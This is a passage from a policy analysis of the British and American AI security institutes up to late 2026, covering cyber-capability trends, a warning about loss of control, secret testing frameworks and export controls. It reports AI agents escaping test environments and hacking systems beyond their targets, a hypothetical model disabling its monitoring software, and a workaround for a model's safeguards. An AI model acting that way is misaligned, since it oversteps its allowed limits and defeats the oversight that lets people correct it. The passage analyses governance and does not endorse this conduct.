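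In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate is based on models completing tasks 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It covers the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

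After a year, the two estimates lead to task lengths that differ by a factor of about two. If models can manage a one-hour task today, they would manage one of about 2.8 hours a year from now with a doubling time of eight months, or about 5.9 hours with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

In its May post the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December OpenAI's GPT-6 and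 GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built. Once several models can finish a range, the institute can no longer use it to tell which is stronger and has to build another.

The institute was already testing models on cyber tasks a year before it changed its name, so the renaming should not get credit for this work. The Trends Report gives success rates on apprentice-level cyber tasks of just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. The results became alarming because the models improved, and the institute would probably have found much the same thing if it had kept its old name and the same testers.

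### The directors' letter to the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 29 November, the institute's two directors wrote to him about the growing risks from AI. At his request, they published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham also answered questions that day from the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who examine the prime minister's work.

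The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes three of the main statements in the directors' letter, which they made with differing certainty. They wrote without hedging that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

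They were just as firm about existing methods for keeping AI safe. They wrote that today's techniques "have significant limitations", and that they knew of no reliable evidence that these would be good enough for far more capable systems. By their account, the techniques might still work, but nobody has good grounds for relying on them once models are much stronger.

The third statement is a forecast, and the directors were far more careful with it. They called themselves "highly uncertain", but believed that without a change of course AI's abilities might grow faster than people's capacity to supervise and control it. They called the consequences only "potentially significant". They gave no probability or date, at least in the passages that Burnham and the press quoted. People who thought the danger quite unlikely and people who expected it within a few years could both sign that statement.

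Burnham read the forecast to the committee, including its hedge. He used stronger language himself, saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He also said that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries and AI companies. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but the measures listed include no new power to make them do so.

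This is the best evidence in the British record that safety advocates gained. Ministers had refocused the institute on weapons, hackers and criminals, yet it publicly told the prime minister that AI might escape human control, and he made preventing that government policy. It is less clear how much the letter itself changed. Burnham had already spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. In the preceding week, a cyber-attack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He drew on all of this when he spoke, and the letter may have given him authority for a view he already held.

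### A tester without legal powers

In February 2025 Kyle said that Labour still intended to make testing before release compulsory. By November 2026, Britain had no law requiring it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October 2026, taking evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, four large AI companies and the institute. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

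The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November, eleven days before the directors' letter. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" and said that access to talent and voluntary cooperation by companies had made it possible. They also said that goodwill is a poor foundation for this work, because it does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

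The MPs listed ten gaps in the British system, several of which bear directly on the institute. They said the system lacked statutory powers to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt a release. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, wanted legislation, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. As a select committee, it can only recommend these changes.

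The 17 days without American models had already shown that the committee's first worry was realistic. Another Labour MP, Anneliese Dodds, had raised a different concern in May. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records her telling the Commons that the institute's testing before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images" and asking whether the voluntary approach needed review. Such images are a present harm, not a catastrophic risk, and her remark does not establish whether the institute had tested that version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. But her point also applies to weapons, because a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result.

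Companies seem to act on some results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and the government wrote in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that it was helping companies to fix them. A developer has its own reasons to fix a flaw when the repair is easy. A finding that would delay a profitable model by months is harder to act on, and the institute can only try to persuade the developer to do so.

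The security reframing caused none of this, because the institute had no legal powers under its old name either. Advocates who judge an institute by whether it brings compulsory testing closer can fairly say that the reframing had not led to such testing by the end of November 2026. They would need a further argument to show that the institute would have done better under its old name.

### Why ministers listened

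The institute became influential after its renaming, but several other factors could explain that. It had steady funding, committed for more than one year at a time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it also drew strong technical people into government for less pay than they could earn elsewhere, and they call its technical staff its most critical asset. Its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so she could take the institute's findings directly to the prime minister.

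The events of 2026 are another explanation, and the timing favours it. The institute had been called the Security Institute for well over a year before Prime Minister Burnham based a policy on its warnings. In between, AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recounts. By mid-September, those incidents and new warnings from researchers had pushed self-improving AI "into the center of public debate", according to the introduction to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview with its fellow Martin. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July. A prime minister in that position would have wanted advice from the government's own experts, whatever their institute was called.

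The reframing may still have contributed through these channels. The Treasury may fund the institute more reliably if it sees it as part of national security, and intelligence officials may speak to it more freely. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director for part of 2026. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's findings as informing daily contact with companies and "national security partners". But the 2023 founding paper had already included security in the institute's scope, and nobody can say how much the new name improved these relations.

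The letter, the primer and the research areas show that the institute still worked on loss of control under its security remit, so such a remit does not necessarily drive out that work. They do not show whether the institute did more on catastrophic risk than it would have done under its old remit, because the evidence covers only one institute, with no comparison, and its money, its staff and the AI models were all changing at once.

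Britain's record also provides little evidence for the survival argument. Since its renaming, the institute has survived a change of prime minister and a change of technology secretary, but both happened within a Labour government. It has been through only one change of governing party, when Labour replaced the Conservatives, and at that time it still had "safety" in its name and bias in its remit.

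## The American institute's record since 2025

The American institute has had to work for a government that disliked it, which the British institute has not yet had to do, so its record is a better test of whether a security remit protects an institute from the executive. The institute survived and went on testing models before release. It lost independence when its superiors replaced an incoming director within days and later had senior staff report to the White House. It also became much less open, because officials told it to stop publishing test results. The federal government gained a great deal of power over AI models, but little of it went to the institute.

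### Testing agreements, a small budget and a director replaced within days

Until the spring of 2026, the record seemed to support people who expected the new remit to protect the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with it after it dropped "safety" from its name. Their agreements with NIST gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not require anyone to publish the results, and they did not cover other leading developers. AI Law Wiki (2026) reported that on 5 May 2026 the institute announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

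Those three companies may have had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the institute's remit. The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, after a new class of them proved very good at finding security flaws. If the companies expected this, they had good reason to be on friendly terms with the government's testers.

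The institute was also still publishing evaluations. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) later cited two of them, both on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, when it asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing.

The institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That ratio roughly fits the £66 million that the British institute reports. Both institutes now have security remits, so the remit cannot explain the gap, and having one has not been enough to get the American institute a large budget.

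In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the institute. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department said it had chosen Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

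The two accounts are compatible, since the department did not explain its change of mind. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and in February the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. If the Post was right, the objection was to Burns's former employer, so a narrower remit could not have helped him. But not all of the government treated Anthropic as a danger. Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was using the company's Mythos Preview model at the time.

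### The June 2026 order and the halt to publication

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Lawfare, the White House had planned a signing ceremony twelve days earlier but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. In those twelve days, officials cut the period of government access to unreleased models from 90 days to 30.

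The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a procedure with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold, and the NSA's director decides.
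3. If the model meets it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order authorises no compulsory licence. It does not mention the American institute. The lead agencies must consult NIST, among others, when they design the procedure, but NIST is not one of the bodies that the NSA's director consults before deciding whether a model is covered. Lawfare observed that the order placed review with the security establishment rather than "the civilian standards office" that had done the government's testing until then.

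This is a serious problem for the survival argument, because once a government treats AI testing as national security work, the NSA has a stronger claim to it than a small office in a standards agency. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

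On 9 June, the Journal reported that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The institute was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen the institute.

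It can be reasonable to hold some results back, because a detailed account of what a model can break into would help an attacker. But the pause continued, and five months later the Associated Press found that the institute had stopped publishing its research. It still issued draft guidance, but outsiders could no longer learn from the institute how a particular model had performed.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

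On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On the evening of 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to withhold both from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

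Lutnick did this through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used such letters fairly often for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that, with this letter, the department was apparently treating an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time. Earlier rules had covered model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The department also counted remote access to a model as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. The stated fear was that military intelligence services in China, Russia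 or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report based on the letter.

The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the models were. The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denied that the technique did this. It said Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, some much weaker,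 and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

A public report from a government tester could have done a lot to settle this. The institute tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones, and Anthropic wrote that the institute's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". But the institute was no longer publishing such findings, so the public knows its verdict only from Anthropic, whose product it had tested. Even if Anthropic reported the verdict faithfully, outsiders can't see what the institute tried or what reservations it had.

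The institute seems to have played a supporting role throughout. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. While Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit, Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the licence terms "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Four days later he lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised government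 testers earlier access, help from its staff and a significant amount of computing power. A testing office with $10 million a year could use that help, but would then depend more on a company it has to judge.

This was a real change for safety advocates who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model, because Washington had taken a widely used model off the market in one evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, but said that this directive did not meet that standard. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn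 on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undercut safety and governance worldwide.

### A vacant post and an unpublished framework

Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always going to be temporary. That may be true, but in its April statement to Mitchell, the department called him "the next Director" and did not mention a short term. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the institute still had no permanent head. Because Raman also runs NIST, the institute has no full-time leader to argue its case in Washington.

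The administration finished the testing framework required by the June order in time for the deadline at the start of August, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and that outside observers had expected to see it. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. According to the AI Now Institute, these companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

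The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and it was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had a direct interest in the second question after going 17 days without new American models.

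In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objected to the structure as well as the secrecy. The NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, should assess the models first, with the agencies keeping the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would give the civilian side a role in the process again, although the research centres would do the testing.

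### Whether the new tests cover loss of control

Officials have publicly described the new tests only as tests of hacking ability. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that they measure "the hacking capabilities" of the most advanced American models, and that the official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The June order is just as narrow, because a model becomes "covered" only through its score on the cyber benchmark. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but scored too low on that benchmark would fall outside the procedure.

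The order does not mention loss of control. A hacking test is still somewhat relevant, because escaping control takes some of the same skills. But the test measures what a model can do, while loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do without being asked. Suppose one model scores above the threshold and reliably stays within its instructions, while another scores just below it and sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The procedure would cover only the first, though the second may well be more dangerous.

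In the week before the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A benchmark of hacking skill would have shown that these models could carry out such attacks, but not whether they would go beyond the targets their testers had set.

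In a separate memorandum of 5 June, the president asked national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. This is the nearest thing to a rule about control, but it covers only the government's own purchases. The unpublished framework may contain more, and the institute may be studying loss of control internally, but the American government, unlike the British, has no publicly stated programme for testing it.

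The American institute has worked on chemistry as well as hacking. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the institute under a partnership announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions about realistic chemistry tasks that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%.

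The researchers also tested whether models refused more often when they rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit. They expected this pattern but did not find it. Models usually answered even the questions they rated as potentially dangerous.

DualChem is useful work on catastrophic risk, and the government chose the subject. However, it concerns misuse, because it measures how much a model helps a novice. The partnership also began before the institute was renamed, so it cannot be credited to the security reframing. Scale, rather than the institute, released the results. Whatever the exact terms of the halt, the public could still learn about the institute's work through a private partner.

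### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gave the official explanation that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. According to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute jointly with him six months earlier, which would have been around April, when the department replaced Burns.

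The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November, citing two former officials who said that staff "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office. An informal arrangement leaves the institute officially in the Commerce Department and makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is giving instructions.

Some critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House could change or suppress the institute's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But Cairncross, who helped order the halt to publication, is now one of the two officials the institute's senior staff report to. While the halt lasts, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone changed a finding before it reached the president.

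Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. The British record somewhat supports this, because the institute there gained influence partly through people with direct access to the prime minister. Trump was also paying more attention to AI by then. At the start of October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. An institute without close ties to the president and his AI officials could easily have become irrelevant.

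The British directors, however, could publish their warning to the prime minister, so voters and MPs could judge his response. The American institute has gained a kind of access without that openness. A larger budget, a permanent director and new public reports would suggest that the White House wants a stronger institute. None of these had appeared by 8 November, but the reporting lines were only weeks old.

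### The effects of the security frame and of the quarrel with Anthropic

Much of the secrecy came from treating AI as a security matter. The NSA routinely works with classified material, so it was always likely to classify a benchmark of hacking ability, whichever companies built the models. Export letters like Lutnick's are also normally private. But a security remit does not require secrecy. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results on Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The White House chose to withhold a framework that the order had not classified, and so American officials applied a respectable reason for secrecy more widely than the order required.

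The strong powers came from security law too. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that lets his department control technologies essential to national security, and on rules about foreign military intelligence. The statute is older than either institute, so he could have used it whatever the American institute was called. Just Security's commentators thought that unless the government would consider broader safety rules for AI, the department might be able to act only through one-off private orders. Such orders would address concerns about foreign spies better than concerns about models that deceive their own operators.

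If the Post's report is accurate, the quarrel with Anthropic is the best available explanation for Burns's removal. The quarrel's role in the export controls is harder to judge. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentator suspected that the model had not seriously frightened officials, and saw the order as a continuation of the quarrel. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things fits that suspicion.

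Two weeks later, though, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to show that Anthropic was not the only target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay dated 26 June, also argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory licensing in practice.

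The administration issued Anthropic a binding order but only made a request of OpenAI. The feud could explain the difference, but so could timing, because Anthropic had already released its model and OpenAI had not. Most plausibly, officials would have restricted models like these anyway, and bad relations made them quicker to compel Anthropic.

Poor preparation probably made things worse. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had been dismissive of the risks and had not hired the experts they needed, which left a "vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan may be a harsh judge because he served the previous administration. But the government already had a testing institute with experience of these models, and did not give it a large budget or a lasting director.

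## Party support in bills, elections and opinion surveys

Because no act of Congress protects the American institute, a future commerce secretary could close it. A statute would make that much harder, so Republican support for one is the most direct test of the survival argument. Republicans have backed such a statute, but some did so in 2024, when the institute still had "safety" in its name.

### Why the 2024 bills failed

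The Future of AI Innovation Act would have put the AI Safety Institute into law. MeriTalk named seven sponsors: three Democrats, three Republicans and an independent, led by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July 2024, and nobody seems to have insisted on a recorded vote. The only AI bill that went to a recorded vote that day would give researchers shared computing power, and it passed by 19 to 7.

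Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, tried to stop the bill. He filed dozens of amendments, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One would have replaced the whole text with a ten-year moratorium on the rules in Biden's executive order on AI. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department, and stopped federal agencies from engaging with the idea that the United States "is fundamentally racist or sexist". No other senator supported the amendment.

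In the dispute over bias, Cruz did better with narrower language on race, sex and equity, which the committee accepted. Transformer quotes a passage requiring the president to prohibit agency guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments", which check whether a system harms some groups more than others.

Cruz's other objections had little to do with bias. He called the institute "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and people from big technology companies. He warned that Congress might handicap American companies in a race with China, and said that the existential dangers of AI "are all theoretical" and that wealthy entrepreneurs were hyping them. Dropping bias from the remit would have answered none of these complaints. The last is an especially serious problem for the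 survival argument, because Cruz was dismissing the risks that a narrower remit was supposed to let the institute keep working on.

Cruz kept objecting after the committee had accepted his equity language. That amendment instructed agencies in general and removed none of the institute's own duties, so he could consistently have wanted further changes. In December, he and a few other Senate Republicans kept several AI bills from being attached to must-pass legislation, the large bills that Congress can't easily let fail. But the reason he gave was that he saw the AI bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024).

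Other AI bills failed along with the institute's. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Mike Johnson, the House speaker, had agreed to pass AI legislation before the end of the year, but Senate Republicans walked away after winning the November elections. Their party was about to take over the White House, so they had good reason to wait whatever the institute was called. The final text of that year's defence bill left out most of the AI proposals but established an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). That is some evidence that the security label helped, although an intelligence centre also fits more naturally in a defence bill than a civilian testing office does.

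Jay Obernolte's House bill of September 2024, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, left "safety" out of the institute's name. Staff described it to FedScoop as "stripped down" compared with the Senate bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists two safety groups, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, among the bill's endorsers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two groups thus accepted a name without "safety" months before either government adopted one.

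Only Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, objected to the name. She said she was "disappointed" by it and feared confusion at home and abroad, though she accepted that the mission would stay the same, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). She also thought the bill's $10 million a year was far too little. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that he did not want to "hand over a blank check". The committee approved the bill by voice vote, but it advanced no further.

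Both chambers' bills died after leaving committee, although one kept the word "safety" and the other dropped it. The bills differed in other ways too, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that the word kept the institute from being written into law. Young planned to reintroduce his bill the next year and was "happy to call it something else".

### Obernolte's bill of June 2026

Obernolte tried again on 18 June 2026, when he introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) with the Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none.

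| | Senate bill, 2024 | House bill, 2024 | House bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Supporters by party | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans, 1 independent (all sponsors) | 8 Democrats, 3 Republicans (co-sponsors) | 2 Democrats, 5 Republicans (co-sponsors) |
| Committee vote | Voice vote | Voice vote | 29–0 |

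The bill would write the security reframing into law. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that members took up, the center would:

- evaluate and improve defences against misuse, including tampering, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards);
- make voluntary agreements with developers to test for risks to national or economic security, such as cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats;
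- evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries, and compare their abilities;
- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them.

Bias is not on the list, and the center would have no power to regulate.

The bill would give the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Those powers would have been useful in June 2026, when the president's order gave the main decisions to the NSA. The bill is much weaker on publication. It says the director "may" publish evaluations, so officials could keep the halt on publication in place without breaking the law. The center could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's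 related activity. Advocates who want testing to lead to binding rules would get a permanent institute, but regulators often could not use its evidence.

In committee, Democrats brought the bill closer to addressing loss of control of AI. Three of their amendments passed by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee. Bill Foster's requires standards for AI agents. Foushee's adds research on explainability and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. George Whitesides's directs the center to evaluate trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development", the subject that most worried the British institute's directors five months later. None of the six duties that the Commerce Department gave the center in 2025 mentions such research. A Republican-led committee evidently could accept work on loss of control under a security title. Foushee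 withdrew another amendment, on assessing AI's safety for children, so present harm stayed out of the bill.

Republicans had also changed their minds about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, although a separate clause ends the center's legal basis five years after enactment. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The new chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed, citing cybersecurity and American leadership in AI. Less than two years earlier, his predecessor had defended $10 million. These figures are authorisations,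 which permit later spending but do not provide it. The center's actual budget in 2026 was no larger than the 2024 House bill had proposed.

The American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee's approval as the latest action. To become law, the bill would have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, someone would have to reintroduce it.

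The unanimous vote marks less of a change than it appears to, because the same committee had approved the 2024 version without a recorded vote against it. The opposition was in the Senate, where Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in 2025. A better test of the security label's effect would be whether he now lets such a bill through.

### The institute as part of a larger bargain

Obernolte took another route on 4 June 2026, when he and the Democrat Lori Trahan, with two more members from each party, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. The 269-page draft would put the center into law with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. It does this by including the text of the 2026 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which had failed in 2024.

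The draft would also override some state laws on AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that these could include three laws on the developers of the most advanced models. Hashim's complaint about packages that tied safety to ethics applies here too. Removing bias from the center's remit doesn't prevent such bundling, and the draft ties the center to overriding state laws, which is also contentious. This time safety advocates may be the ones who object, since state laws bind companies and the center can't.

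Obernolte also did not always frame AI policy in terms of security. On 23 July he and Scott Franklin, another Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. The bill would require large developers to have independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". At least some Republicans could name the danger directly and attach legal duties to it, which goes well beyond the center's remit.

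### Senator Budd's letter

The day after the committee vote, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the White House about the halt to the institute's publications. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) is the clearest case of a Republican defending the institute against a Republican White House.

Budd accepted that the NSA should have a large role and wanted it to work with the institute. He asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's staff had become a trusted resource for American companies. He added that the institute's public tests had shown businesses the security flaws in Chinese models. He sent copies to the treasury, commerce and homeland security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA.

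As the survival argument predicts, a conservative senator approved of much about an institute that dealt with security and China, and he wrote nothing about censorship. But the letter did not end the halt. He also based his case on what the institute does for American companies, so it is hard to say whether he would defend it as warmly after a damaging report on an American model. Republican goodwill was not new either, since Mike Rounds, another Republican senator, had praised NIST's services in 2024.

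### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by a margin that few had predicted. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they could win as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. He thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but he did not think AI had decided many votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

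Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy. Most of the measures were about data centers, which people can vote against because of their electricity bills or the noise, so these results are poor evidence of concern about AI catastrophe.

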